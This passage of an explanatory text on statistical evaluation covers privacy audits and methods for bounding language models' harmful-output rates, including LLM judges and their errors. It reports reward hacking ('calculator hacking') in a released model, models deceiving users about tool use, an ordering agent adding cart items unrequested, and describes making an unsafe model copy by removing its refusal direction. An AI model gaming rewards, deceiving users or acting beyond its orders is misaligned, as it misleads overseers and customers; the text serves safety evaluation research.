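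Modi and colleagues then changed the training so that it periodically scores each record by how unusual it looks to the current model and stops using the records with the highest scores. Each score depends only on the record and on a model that is already private. They prove that neighbouring datasets still differ by at most one record after this filtering, so the proved limit on ε stays the same. But the audited ε fell to about zero, with little loss of accuracy, when the attacker could supply only ordinary images and see only the finished model.

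They give two possible explanations: either the true ε is much smaller than the proved bound, or existing audits cannot detect what still leaks. The second is hard to dismiss, because a canary is usually an unusual record, such as a mislabelled image, and the filter removes unusual records. However, Modi and colleagues also tested canaries designed to get past the filter, and these too gave lower values with the filter than without it. They also checked whether the filter exposed other people's records and found nothing comparable to the exposure of a canary in ordinary DP-SGD, but only the proved bound covers attacks nobody has tried.

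An audit can therefore refute a claimed limit on ε, but a low result does not confirm one. Tramèr and colleagues said this about their own test. The privacy claim covered every possible canary, and they had tried only 25 images, so a canary that revealed nothing would not have confirmed the claim. A low result can also come from too few training runs or a poor attack.

This makes it risky to follow Modi and colleagues' proposal to treat a low audited ε as a goal. They argue that it measures the attacks people can carry out today, and that developers who try to lower it will push auditors to invent better ones. They accept that it will change as attacks improve and is not a guarantee. Keinan and colleagues worry that developers could use audits as a "fig leaf" for poor privacy. One safeguard would be to run the same audit on a copy of the program with far too little noise. If the audited ε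 is still close to zero, the audit is too weak to support any conclusion about the original.

### Why this claim is easy to test

Differential privacy suits this kind of test because its specification is a statement about probabilities, which an auditor can estimate by counting how often an outcome occurs. The auditor doesn't first have to work out what the specification implies for an experiment.

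The auditor also controls the randomness and can use fresh random numbers for each training run, which makes the trials independent. By contrast, responses collected from similar requests may be related in ways the tester can't see. Scoring a guess requires no judgement, because the auditor knows whether the canary was included.

The test also does not have to resemble ordinary use. Waymo's crash record is informative only about the kinds of streets where its cars have driven, but a differential-privacy claim covers every pair of neighbouring datasets, so a violation counts even if the auditor chose the strangest record available. The image with the wrong label and the checkerboard was therefore a fair test. The datasets of four and five records were also fair, provided that the published limit was supposed to hold for datasets of any size.

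The auditor must still assume that the audited program is the same as the one in use. Wang and colleagues ran three of their four audits with a different version of Opacus from the one in the published code, because that code did not match the papers' descriptions. Those three audits are evidence against the algorithms as described in the papers, but they do not directly test the programs the developers released.

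## Harmful-output rates of language models: clean test results and rare failures

A limit on how often a language model responds harmfully is a statement about probabilities, like a privacy guarantee, but developers usually have no proof of it. They rely on tests, most often a benchmark, which is a fixed set of a few hundred harmful requests. A clean result on a benchmark is good evidence that a model has no common failures but weak evidence about rare ones. To learn about rare failures, researchers extrapolate from the worst prompts they have, sample from a deliberately unsafe copy of the model, or add up the probabilities of harmful responses.

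### What a clean benchmark establishes

The table applies the Clopper-Pearson formula to clean results on three public benchmarks and on a larger test. The last two columns give the probability that a model with the stated rate of harmful responses would produce none.

| Test | Requests | 95% upper bound | Chance of a clean result at a rate of 1% | Chance of a clean result at a rate of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
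| StrongREJECT | 313 | 0.95% | 4.3% | 73% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 0.75% | 1.8% | 67% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 0.57% | 0.5% | 59% |
| Larger test | 2,995 | 0.10% | under 0.1% | 5.0% |

A clean result on AdvBench is strong evidence against a harmful-output rate of 1%, but a model with a rate of 0.1% would still pass more than half the time. Kaur uses such figures to answer critics who think safety benchmarks are close to worthless. A test needs 299 requests to support a limit of 1%, and most public benchmarks are larger than that. None of the eight benchmarks Kaur examined has the 2,995 requests needed to support a limit of 0.1%. Kaur works at a security company's laboratory, but the argument relies only on the binomial formula, so anyone can check it.

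Comparing two models takes more data than bounding the rate of one. Suppose a developer claims that a new model has a harmful-output rate of 0.5%, down from 1% for the old one. Kaur calculates that a test needs about 3,700 requests for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting this improvement. A test the size of AdvBench has a 23% chance of detecting it.

These calculations treat the requests as independent, although benchmark writers often produce many requests from one template. Statisticians allow for such groups by dividing the number of requests by the design effect,

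1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of requests in a group and ρ is the correlation between their results. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so 520 requests carry about as much information as 274 independent ones. That is fewer than 299, so a clean result would no longer support a limit of 1%. The correction is only approximate. In a more extreme case, an expert sends a model a hundred messages and bases each one on the previous reply. Kaur counts this as a single trial.

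The upper bound also applies only to requests like those in the benchmark. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real requests from a public collection of conversations. On a common measure of shared vocabulary, the benchmark requests scored 0.18 against each other and 0.057 against the real ones. This is unsurprising because most users do not ask for help with crimes. The benchmarks may still resemble what attackers send, but Kaur knew of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

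### Writing the distribution into the claim

Lumos, the specification language of Chaudhary and colleagues, makes the distribution of requests part of the claim. To specify safety in long conversations, for example, a programmer arranges harmful questions in a network and links those with similar meanings. The program then picks a random path through the network and sends the model the questions along it in order. Each conversation is one trial, which the model fails if it gives any harmful response. The paths are independent draws from the same distribution, so the Clopper-Pearson formula applies without a design-effect correction, even if many paths share questions.

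Chaudhary and colleagues report with 95% confidence that the small language model Qwen-3 (4B) had at least a 24% chance of revealing private email information when requests came from an adversarial distribution. Qwen-VL, a model that also interprets images, gave safe answers at most 10% of the time in driving scenes involving a right turn in the rain. These bounds show that both models exceed even a very lenient limit on harmful outputs for those distributions. A good result would support a limit only for the programmed distribution, and whoever programmed it would still have to show that real users or attackers behave similarly.

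### Weighing a clean result against one failure

Kaur also calculates how far a test result should change someone's beliefs. Take two hypotheses, that a model's rate of harmful responses is 0.1% and that it is 0.05%. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the result under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second. By Bayes' theorem, it multiplies the odds between them. For 520 harmless responses it is

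(0.999/0.9995)^520 = 0.77

For someone who started with even odds, the clean result lowers the probability of the higher rate only from 50% to 44%. One harmful response among the 520 would have a likelihood ratio of 1.54 and raise the probability from 50% to 61%.

The clean result is much stronger evidence if the hypotheses are rates of 1% and 0.5%. Its likelihood ratio is then 0.073, and the probability of the higher rate falls to 7%. Kaur finds that, when the second rate is half the first, a clean result and a single failure are equally strong evidence if the higher rate is 0.133%. The single failure is stronger evidence below that threshold, and the clean result is stronger above it. The threshold falls as the test grows, to about 0.0007% for 100,000 requests.

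Kaur's claim that a clean result can outweigh a failure is less surprising than it sounds. At a rate of 1%, 520 requests should produce about five harmful responses, and at 0.5% they should produce two or three, so a single harmful response favours the lower rate by a factor of 6.8. Kaur acknowledges that this happens whenever the higher rate is above 0.267%. One failure counts against the model but carries less weight than a clean result would in its favour only when the higher rate is between 0.133% and 0.267%.

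The comparison also depends on the choice of hypotheses. If one hypothesis is that the model never produces the harmful output, a single confirmed failure refutes it. Kaur similarly argues that a failure testers can reproduce is strong evidence that the model can produce the harmful output, while a clean result is almost as likely from a model that rarely produces it as from one that cannot.

The amount of evidence a developer needs before releasing a model depends on how bad each possible mistake would be. Suppose releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and the model is initially as likely to be unsafe as safe. The developer should then wait until the odds that the model is unsafe have fallen to 1 to 100. This takes 915 harmless responses if an unsafe model responds harmfully 1% of the time and a safe one 0.5%, and 9,204 if those rates are 0.1% and 0.05%.

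A test that better distinguishes unsafe models from acceptable ones needs fewer trials. Suppose an expert's attack succeeds 90% of the time against an unsafe model and 10% of the time against an acceptable one. One failed attack divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. It would take about 4,400 harmless responses to reduce the odds as much when the hypothesised harmful-output rates are 0.1% and 0.05%. But if the attack also succeeds 85% of the time against acceptable models, even five failed attacks divide the odds by only 7.6. Kaur made up these success rates for illustration. To measure actual rates, a tester would have to try the attack on reference models already known to be unsafe or acceptable.

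### What developers have published

In a preliminary review of nine documents that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published about their models between 2023 and May 2025, Kaur found only one result with exact numbers of both failures and tests. None of the documents gave enough information to tell how far the trials depended on each other. The review is too old to describe current practice.

Anthropic's July 2023 model card for Claude 2 shows why these details matter. It reports harmful responses to 4 of 328 requests, which gives a 95% interval of 0.33 to 3.09% for the share of such requests that get a harmful response. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each request and did not report how many of the 1,640 were harmful. If each of the four requests produced between one and five harmful responses, the observed rate per response was between 0.24 and 1.2%. A user normally receives one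 response, so claims about use should rest on the rate per response. Kaur proposes that developers publish the unit of each trial, the exact counts, the upper bound and the threshold they set in advance. Most of this would take no extra work, because they already have the data.

### The same request 10,000 times

A limit of 0.1% allows 1,000 harmful responses in every million. Even at a rate of one in a million, a model that answers a million requests a day gives one harmful response a day on average. Developers therefore need to know harmful-output rates that are far too low to measure with a benchmark.

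In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent each of the 313 StrongREJECT requests 10,000 times to each of five open models. At temperature 0, Llama-3.1-8B responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests. At temperature 1.0, it responded harmfully to 74% of them at least once in 10,000 attempts. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the figures were 0.3% and 18%. Llama-3.1-8B failed on fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B at first, but on more after about 1,000 attempts.

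A single refusal is weak evidence about how a model will respond to the same request next time. A prompt's elicitation probability is the probability that a response to it is harmful. A model's overall rate of harmful responses is the average of these probabilities, weighted by how often people send each prompt. If most of the probabilities are close to zero, a few prompts with higher probabilities can account for nearly all the harmful responses.

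### Extrapolating from the worst prompts

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, most of them from Anthropic, tried to predict the highest elicitation probability in a large set of prompts from a much smaller set. They first turn each elicitation probability p into a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

which rises as p rises. Let S(ψ) be the share of prompts with a score above ψ. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, gives reasons to expect that for high scores

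ln S(ψ) = aψ + b

where a is negative. Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores in the small set. The score that only one prompt in n exceeds is the one for which S(ψ) = 1/n, so

ψ = −(ln n + b)/a

If Q(n) is the elicitation probability with this score, then

−ln Q(n) = C × n^(−k)

where C = e^(b/a) and k = −1/a.

For example, suppose one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10^-6 and one in 1,000 has one above 10^-4. The exponent has shrunk from -6 to -4, or to two thirds of its size, and the formula shrinks it by the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. It therefore predicts that one prompt in 10,000 has a probability above 0.2%, one in 100,000 above 1.7%, and one in a million above 6.5%. A developer who tested only the first 1,000 prompts would probably have seen no harmful responses.

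Jones and colleagues tested the extrapolation method on four Claude models, using 100,000 generated prompts about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence because this takes only a single pass through the model. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were wrong by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. They were within one order of magnitude 72% of the time, so some of the others must have been much further off. The extrapolation method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method, and forecasting too low is the worse error in a safety test.

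In a smaller test that came closer to measuring harm, Jones and colleagues sampled full responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a keyword for the substance. The average error fell to 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 1.5. Part of the improvement probably comes from the higher probabilities in this test, which leave less room for error because no forecast or result can exceed 100%. In three quarters of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the worst prompt's probability would exceed 50%.

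The forecasts come without confidence bounds, so they cannot support or refute a limit as a count of harmful responses can. They also assume that future prompts follow the same distribution as the test prompts and that the line stays straight. Jones and colleagues checked the line over at most three orders of magnitude, but a developer with 1,000 test prompts and a billion requests a day would have to extend it over six. Butler and Finelli's fitted curve for software repairs relies on the same kind of inference. The forecasts for language models are easier to check, because a widely used model receives a thousand times as many requests as there are test prompts within minutes. Jones and colleagues suggest updating the forecast as requests arrive.

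### Sampling from an unsafe copy

Jones and colleagues measured one fixed sentence partly because counting rare harmful responses takes so much computation. Angell and colleagues reduce that computation with importance sampling, an old technique for estimating the probability of rare events. They make a copy of the model that responds harmfully much more often, sample from the copy, and correct for the difference.

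To make the copy, they find a direction in the model's internal activity that is linked to refusing, and partly remove it. The estimate of the original model's elicitation probability is

(1/k) × Σ h(x) × p(x)/q(x)

where the sum runs over k responses from the copy. h(x) is 1 if the judge finds response x harmful and 0 otherwise, p(x) is the probability that the original model gives this response, and q(x) is the probability that the copy does. If the original gives a certain harmful response once in a million attempts and the copy gives it once in a hundred, each appearance counts as one ten-thousandth of a harmful response.

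The copy has to be unsafe but still similar to the original, because large differences make the weights p(x)/q(x) vary widely and the estimate unreliable. To keep the copy similar, Angell and colleagues can remove less of the refusal direction, mix the copy's token probabilities with the original's, or switch back to the original model after the first few tokens. They use a tenth of the requests to choose the combination that should give the least variable estimate.

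In a comparison with counts from 10,000 ordinary responses, importance sampling needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples for the same accuracy. It could estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples, whereas 500 ordinary responses would contain no harmful ones 95% of the time. The method also worked for invented facts and flattering agreement with the user, and its advantage was larger for the rarer behaviour.

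The check does not cover the lowest probabilities. Even the count from 10,000 responses is imprecise, since ten harmful ones give a 95% interval from 0.05 to 0.18%. The comparison also left out every request that had produced no harmful responses in 10,000. Some published estimates are as low as 5 × 10^-12, which is too low to confirm by counting ordinary responses.

An estimate can also be far too low if the copy rarely produces one kind of harmful response. Suppose the original gives such a response once in 1,000 attempts and the copy once in a million. A sample of 1,000 responses from the copy then has a 99.9% chance of missing it. If the response does appear, it gets a weight of 1,000, which pushes the estimate to about 100%. The estimate is therefore right on average over many samples, even though nearly all of them miss the harmful response.

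This makes importance sampling better at refuting a limit than at supporting one. The estimate is never negative and its average is the true rate, so it has at most a 5% chance of being 20 times the true rate or more. An estimate of 2% or more therefore refutes a limit of 0.1% with 95% confidence, however badly the tester chose the copy. A stake of 20 is convincing in a betting test for the same reason. But a very low estimate supports the limit only if the copy produces every important kind of harmful response often enough.

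Faster estimates also made it practical to study small changes in wording. Angell and colleagues used another language model, Grok-3, to reword 309 of the requests 25 times each without trying to bypass refusals. Rewording one request raised the estimated probability that Phi-4 would respond harmfully from about one in a million to 19%. A low probability of a harmful response to one version of a request is therefore poor evidence that the probability is low for other versions.

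Angell and colleagues then used 30% of the rewordings to predict the worst elicitation probability in the other 70%. If F(τ) is the share of prompts with a probability of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds τ is

1 − F(τ)^n

The predictions were accurate, but the test was easy. The rewordings were divided at random, so versions of the same request probably appeared on both sides of the split. Predicting the response to entirely new requests would be harder.

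### Adding up harmful branches

Nazeri and colleagues calculate part of the elicitation probability instead of estimating it. Their method treats the possible responses to one prompt as a tree in which each branch adds a token. Multiplying the token probabilities along a path gives the probability that a response starts that way. If a partial response is already harmful, every continuation of it counts as harmful too, so the method adds the partial response's probability to a running total and stops exploring that branch. The total includes only harmful responses and counts none twice, so it is a lower bound on the elicitation probability and can only rise as the search continues.

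The search cannot cover the whole tree, so it starts with the branches that are both probable and similar to harmful text in the model's internal activity. A poor choice of branches lowers the bound but does not make it false. In one experiment, the search found an improbable token that reliably led the model into a harmful response. Random sampling would almost never have found this token. A developer could use such a discovery to retrain the model.

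Nazeri and colleagues compared their lower bound with a Clopper-Pearson upper bound on four prompts, allowing each method about 1,000 generated tokens. For the prompt with the smallest gap, the lower bound was 1.3 × 10^-6 and the upper bound was 10%, about five orders of magnitude apart. The largest gap between nonzero bounds was 33 orders of magnitude, from 3.6 × 10^-34 to 26%. In two cases the search found nothing harmful and the lower bound was zero.

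The upper bounds were so high partly because 1,000 tokens amount to very few responses. A clean result with an upper bound of 26% implies a sample of 12 responses. With 3,000 harmless responses, the two-sided upper bound would be 0.12%, but the smallest gap would still be about three orders of magnitude, and the true probability could lie anywhere within it.

Even a tiny lower bound on the probability of a harmful response refutes the claim that a model never responds harmfully to a prompt. A lower bound of 1.3 × 10^-6 also refutes a limit of one in a million, which would take many millions of responses to refute by plain sampling. But it does not refute a limit of 0.1%, and no lower bound can support the claim that a model stays within any limit.

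The bound is certain only for the stated definition of harm and sampling settings. In three of the four experiments, a response counted as harmful if it contained any of three listed terms, so a warning that mentioned one of them would count. Raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1.0 increased the lower bound for one prompt from about 4 × 10^-19 to 4 × 10^-7. Rounding in the computer could also shift the total slightly, but by far less than these gaps.

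### Testing without access to the model's weights

Importance sampling and the branch method both require access to a model's internals, which companies rarely give to outsiders. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) presents RareTrap, a method that needs only prompts and responses. It reaches a rare event through a series of more common ones. To estimate how often responses are extremely long, for example, a tester could keep the tenth of prompts that produced the longest responses, generate variations that produce responses at least as long, and again keep the top tenth. If 20% of the prompts reach the target length after three such rounds, the estimated probability is 0.1³ × 0.2, or 1 in 5,000.

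Eshra and colleagues applied this method to excessive length and repetition in ten open models, and to excessive length in GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with as few as 200 responses per estimate. They have not yet tested it on harmful content. The method needs a graded measure rather than a yes-or-no judgement, because the tester has to know which harmless responses came closest to harm.

The distribution of prompts is also artificial. The method uses a second language model to turn random numbers into sequences of tokens, which makes the distribution exact and repeatable but unlike what people type. Eshra and colleagues warn against reading the probabilities as rates in real use. The probabilities are more useful for comparing models under identical conditions.

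### What each method can support or refute

The claim in the table is that a model responds harmfully at most 0.1% of the time to prompts drawn from a given distribution. The extrapolation and the branch method produce evidence about individual prompts, so a tester would have to combine the results over the distribution before checking the claim.

| Method | Can it support the limit? | Can it refute the limit? | Main assumption besides an accurate judge |
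|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | Yes, with 2,995 or more harmless responses | Yes, with 7 or more harmful responses in 3,000 | Independent trials |
| Extrapolation from the worst prompts | No, because it has no confidence bound | No, but it can give a warning before any failure occurs | The line fitted to the highest scores continues |
| Importance sampling | Only if the unsafe copy covers every important kind of harm | Yes, with an estimate of 2% or more | Exact probabilities from both models |
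| Adding up harmful branches | No | Yes, if the total exceeds 0.1% | Exact token probabilities |

Of the four methods, only plain sampling can support the limit without a further assumption about where the harmful responses lie. It also requires the most testing, especially when the limit is very low.

### Rates predicted before release and measured afterwards

None of these methods shows whether the test prompts resemble those people will send. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI tested this directly. They take real ChatGPT conversations with an existing model, remove identifying details, and cut each one off after a user message. The new model then writes the next response. A grading program labels each response, and the share showing a given kind of misbehaviour is the predicted rate for the new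 model. After release, they apply the same grader to real traffic and compare the two rates.

Williams and colleagues studied four releases in the GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing forbidden sexual content or deceiving users about tool use. Most predicted rates were within a factor of two to five of the observed rates. Across 60 comparisons from three releases, the correlation between the logarithms of predicted and observed rates was 0.91.

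That correlation is less impressive than it looks because some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others. Assuming that nothing changes from one model to the next might also give a high correlation. Williams and colleagues preregistered a test against this assumption for GPT-5.4, and the simulation did not pass. It was more accurate for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour but no more accurate on average (p = 0.66). In a second preregistered test, covering nine kinds of misbehaviour, the simulation did better than predictions from prompts that OpenAI had selected because they had caused trouble in the past. That result only just met the usual 5% threshold (p = 0.047).

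The simulation did better where rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, predicting the direction of change correctly 84% of the time. In the cases where the two methods could be compared, the simulation was right 92% of the time and predictions from the troublesome prompts were right 54% of the time. This is useful because a developer most needs a warning when a new model is worse. But Williams and colleagues could identify these cases only afterwards, since nobody can know before a release which rates will change that much.

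The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking, which means finding a way to score well without doing the task as intended. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the observed rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. A confidence bound would not have prevented this mistake. If the prediction had come from 2 cases in 100,000 simulated responses, the 95% upper bound would have been 6.3 per 100,000, less than a fifth of the observed rate.

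Two auxiliary assumptions could have failed: that conversations with the older model resemble those with the new one, and that the simulation reproduces the conditions in which the released model works. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 again on conversations from its own release, so any remaining error had to come from the simulated conditions. These conditions caused most of the largest errors, and tools that depend on outside information are especially hard to simulate. With a perfect simulation, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

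Williams and colleagues fixed their predictions for GPT-5.4 before looking at the data from real use, but their method included a change made after the model came out, so the predictions were not strictly made before its release. They carried out the whole analysis of the earlier models retrospectively. The conversations came only from users who allow OpenAI to use their data, and excluded business customers, programming tools and anything with an attached file.

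Misbehaviour rates in real traffic also often changed more within a single release period than from one model to the next. OpenAI altered the models' standing instructions during these periods, which may explain some of the variation. Williams and colleagues now think that the most recent conversations give better predictions than a longer history. They repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of conversations that outsiders can use without access to company data, and got weaker but still informative predictions.

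The simulation uses plain sampling, so it cannot measure the rarest failures. A failure that occurs once in a million conversations would appear about once in all 1.3 million. The simulation also uses the same grader before and after release. If the grader misses half of all harmful responses both times, the predicted and observed rates will agree, but both will be half the true rate.

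## When the judge of harmful outputs makes mistakes

Confidence bounds on harmful outputs assume that someone labels every response correctly. People can label 3,000 responses by hand, but Angell and colleagues collected 3.13 million from each of their models. At one response a minute, a person would need about 26 working years to read the output of a single model. Large tests therefore rely on an automated judge, usually another language model, whose mistakes can be much more common than harmful responses. If the judge wrongly flags 1 in 100 harmless responses, and 1 in 1,000 of the model's responses is harmful, there will be about ten false alarms for every harmful response.

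### From flags to a harmful-output rate

The true-positive and false-positive rates used in privacy audits also describe a judge's errors. Here TPR is the probability that the judge flags a harmful response, and FPR the probability that it flags a harmless one. If r is the model's true harmful-output rate, the share of all responses that the judge flags is on average

f = r × TPR + (1 − r) × FPR

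Solving for r gives

r = (f − FPR)/(TPR − FPR)

This is the Rogan-Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from a screening test that makes mistakes. Epidemiologists have recently used such corrections to estimate the prevalence of COVID-19, as Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) mention in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*.

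Suppose the limit is 0.1%, and the judge catches 80% of harmful responses and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. The flag rate is then 1.00% if the model is never harmful and 1.08% if it is exactly at the limit. In a test of 3,000 responses, we would expect about 30 flags in the first case and 32 in the second, but chance typically moves the count by five or six. Nearly half the time, a harmless model would get fewer than 30 flags, and the correction would give a negative harmful-output rate.

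Judging more responses makes the flag rate more precise, and this is cheap. But the tester also needs to know the false-positive rate, which takes harmless responses that people have labelled by hand. An error of 0.04 percentage points in this rate shifts the estimate of r by 0.05 points, half the limit. To measure the false-positive rate that precisely with 95% confidence, the tester needs

1.96² × 0.01 × 0.99/0.0004² ≈ 238,000

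hand-labelled harmless responses. Without any judge, 2,995 hand-labelled responses are enough to support the limit if none is harmful. In this example the judge would create far more human work than it saved.

### A pass mark that allows for judge error

Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, turn the correction into a test that puts the burden of proof on the developer. It presumes that the model's harmful-output rate is at or above the limit, and the model passes only if the judge flags few enough responses to reject this. People first label a small set of responses, which the judge also labels, and the comparison gives estimates of TPR and FPR. The judge then labels a much larger set alone. For a limit L, a model exactly at the limit has an expected flag rate of

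f_L = L × TPR + (1 − L) × FPR

and the model passes if its observed flag rate is below

f_L − 1.645 × √[f_L(1 − f_L)/N + L² × TPR(1 − TPR)/n₁ + (1 − L)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/n₀]

Here N is the number of responses that only the judge labels, and n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of harmful and harmless responses in the hand-labelled set. The terms under the root account for chance variation in the flag rate and for errors in the estimates of TPR and FPR. The factor 1.645 sets the probability of wrongly passing a model at about 5%.

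In their simulations, Feng and colleagues used a 25% limit on harmful outputs, 100 hand-labelled responses and 10,000 judged ones. Suppose that 20 of the 100 are harmful, and that the judge catches 90% of harmful responses and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones. A system exactly at the limit would have an expected flag rate of 30%, but the pass mark is a flag rate of 25.0%, which corresponds to a true harmful-output rate of 18.7%. With the 100 hand labels alone, the pass mark would be a harmful-output rate of 17.9%, so the judge helps a little. If the tester knew the judge's error rates exactly, the pass mark would correspond to 24.1%, so nearly all of the gap between 18.7% and the 25% limit comes from uncertainty about those error rates.

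Feng and colleagues ran experiments on real data, using two collections of toxic or hateful comments, which small language models classified, and a set of Alpaca-7B's answers to potentially unsafe requests. Llama models served as judges. The test kept wrong passes to about 5%. With a good judge, the test passed acceptable models considerably more often than one that used hand labels alone, but with a poor judge it could do worse. On one of the comment collections, combining several prompts for the judge lowered both of the judge's error rates.

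These results don't carry over to rare harm. The paper describes its guarantee as valid for finite samples, but the theorem limits wrong passes to 5% plus a remainder that shrinks only as the samples grow. The proof also relies on normal approximations, which Feng and colleagues acknowledge may be inaccurate for rare failures. At a limit of 0.1%, 100 responses from a borderline model will contain no harmful ones 90% of the time, leaving none to estimate TPR from. If the tester estimates a false-positive rate of 1% from 100 harmless responses, the pass mark is below zero, so no model can pass.

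Even with 238,000 hand-labelled harmless responses and unlimited judged responses, a model at half the limit would pass only about 60% of the time. With 30,000 hand-labelled responses and no judge, it would pass about 92% of the time.

### Combining judged and hand-labelled responses

Prediction-powered inference avoids estimating TPR and FPR separately. It takes the judge's flag rate on the large set and corrects it by the average difference between the judge's labels and people's labels on the small set. If the judge flags 30% of the large set, and on the small set flags 12 more responses per 100 than people do, the estimate is 18%. A refined version, called PPI++, uses

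estimate = human rate on small set + λ × (judge's rate on large set − judge's rate on small set)

and chooses λ to make the estimate as precise as possible. If the judge is poor, λ is close to zero and the estimate depends almost entirely on the human labels. The Rogan-Gladen correction has the opposite problem, because it divides by TPR − FPR, and a poor judge makes this number small.

Chen and colleagues prove that, in large samples, even the basic prediction-powered method is more precise than the Rogan-Gladen correction unless the judge is perfect. They compared the methods on people's preferences between Claude Opus 4's answers and those of three other models, with 414 to 494 comparisons per pair. They kept a tenth of the human verdicts and used GPT-4o-mini or GPT-5.2 to judge the rest. Over 1,000 random splits, the 90% intervals for Claude's win rate were on average 27 to 30 percentage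 points wide with PPI++ and 76 to 96 points wide with Rogan-Gladen. For three of the six combinations of judge and model pair, intervals from the uncorrected judge never contained the true win rate.

A constrained-likelihood estimator can be slightly more accurate than PPI++ and similar methods when hand labels are scarce. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) find the values of r, TPR and FPR that make all the observed labels most probable, while keeping TPR and FPR within ranges calculated from the hand-labelled set. On real data, this reduced the average squared error by up to about 9% compared with those methods. Treating responses separately according to the judge's confidence raised the reduction to about 30% when there were few hand labels.

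The restriction makes the estimate less variable but can also bias it. In a simplified analysis with fixed values for TPR and FPR instead of ranges, Shen and colleagues show that the bias from wrong values remains however much data the tester collects, so the unrestricted methods are more accurate once there is enough data. PPI++ is therefore the safer choice when the tester has many hand labels. It also provides a confidence interval, which a tester needs to check a limit, whereas the gains reported for the constrained method are in average error.

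Neither approach helps much if false alarms greatly outnumber harmful responses. The formulas of Shen and colleagues imply that, for PPI++ and for likelihood without restrictions, even unlimited judged responses can reduce the variance of the estimate by at most

(TPR − FPR)² × r(1 − r)/[f(1 − f)]

| True harmful-output rate | Harm the judge catches | Harmless responses it flags | Largest reduction in variance |
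|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 90% | 10% | 57% |
| 0.1% | 80% | 1% | 6% |
| 0.1% | 80% | 0.01% | 71% |

With the judge from the worked example, 1,000 hand labels combined with any number of judged responses give about as precise an estimate as 1,062 hand labels alone. The judge becomes useful when its false-positive rate is well below the harmful-output rate.

People can check every response that the judge flags. Suppose the judge labels 3,744 responses and flags 37, and people find that all 37 are harmless. If the judge catches 80% of harmful responses, the 95% upper bound on the harmful-output rate is 0.1%. Without the judge, people would have to label 2,995 responses and find no harm to get the same bound. But the bound depends on the judge's true-positive rate, which is the share of harmful responses it catches. If the judge catches only 20%, the upper bound is 0.4%. Measuring the true-positive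 rate requires harmful responses, and a fairly safe model produces few of them, so testers are likely to take them from other models or write their own.

### A check that flagged nothing

*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an automated check whose true-positive rate was close to zero. The check was part of a commercial agent (a language model that uses software tools) that took orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. It flagged none of 100 simulated conversations, in which human review confirmed 23 distinct defects. Defects in the wider project included items added to the cart without a request and orders placed without clear confirmation.

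If the check flags nothing (f = 0), the Rogan-Gladen correction gives an estimate of zero or below, whatever the true rate is. Zhang and colleagues conclude that such a check cannot bound the true rate. This is not true in general, but it is true if the check's true-positive rate might be zero, because the check could then flag nothing even if every conversation were defective. If the tester knew that the check caught 20% of defective conversations, no flags in 100 conversations would put the 95% upper bound on the true rate at about 15%.

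The language model inside the check had detected many of the problems. In a set of 220 conversations, it wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125, and 114 of these notes concerned the cart or the confirmation of an order. But its scoring form had categories only for intent, brand voice and personalisation, so it marked 113 of the 114 under brand voice. A conversation failed only if the agent crashed, gave no answer or broke a fixed rule, so these scores did not affect the final decision.

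The study is therefore weak evidence about how well language models recognise defects, but it shows that the true-positive rate used in the correction must cover the whole process that leads to a reported failure. Running a few conversations with known defects through that process would have revealed the missing connection.

### Error rates that change with the model

Hand labels are expensive, so a tester who has measured a judge's error rates on one model may want to reuse those rates for the next. The Rogan-Gladen correction allows this if the error rates stay the same. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested that assumption on multiple-choice questions with known answers. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered the questions, and Mistral Large judged whether their reasoning led to the correct answer.

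On the biology questions, Gemma was right 76.6% of the time and Qwen 71.8%. The judge approved 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers and 60.5% of its wrong ones. It approved 69.9% of all Gemma's answers, so a correction with Qwen's error rates puts Gemma's accuracy at

(69.9 − 60.5)/(98.8 − 60.5) ≈ 25%

The correction fails because the judge approved only about 75% of Gemma's correct answers. With the correction, Gemma appeared to be 33 points worse than Qwen (95% interval 19 to 49 points worse), although it was really 4.8 points better. Without the correction, Gemma appeared to be 12.7 points worse, which was also wrong but by less.

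Measuring the judge's error rates separately for each model did not fully solve the problem. The Rogan-Gladen interval then ran from 64 points worse to 53 points better. PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but it estimated the lead at 15 points, and its interval of 6 to 24 points excluded the true difference.

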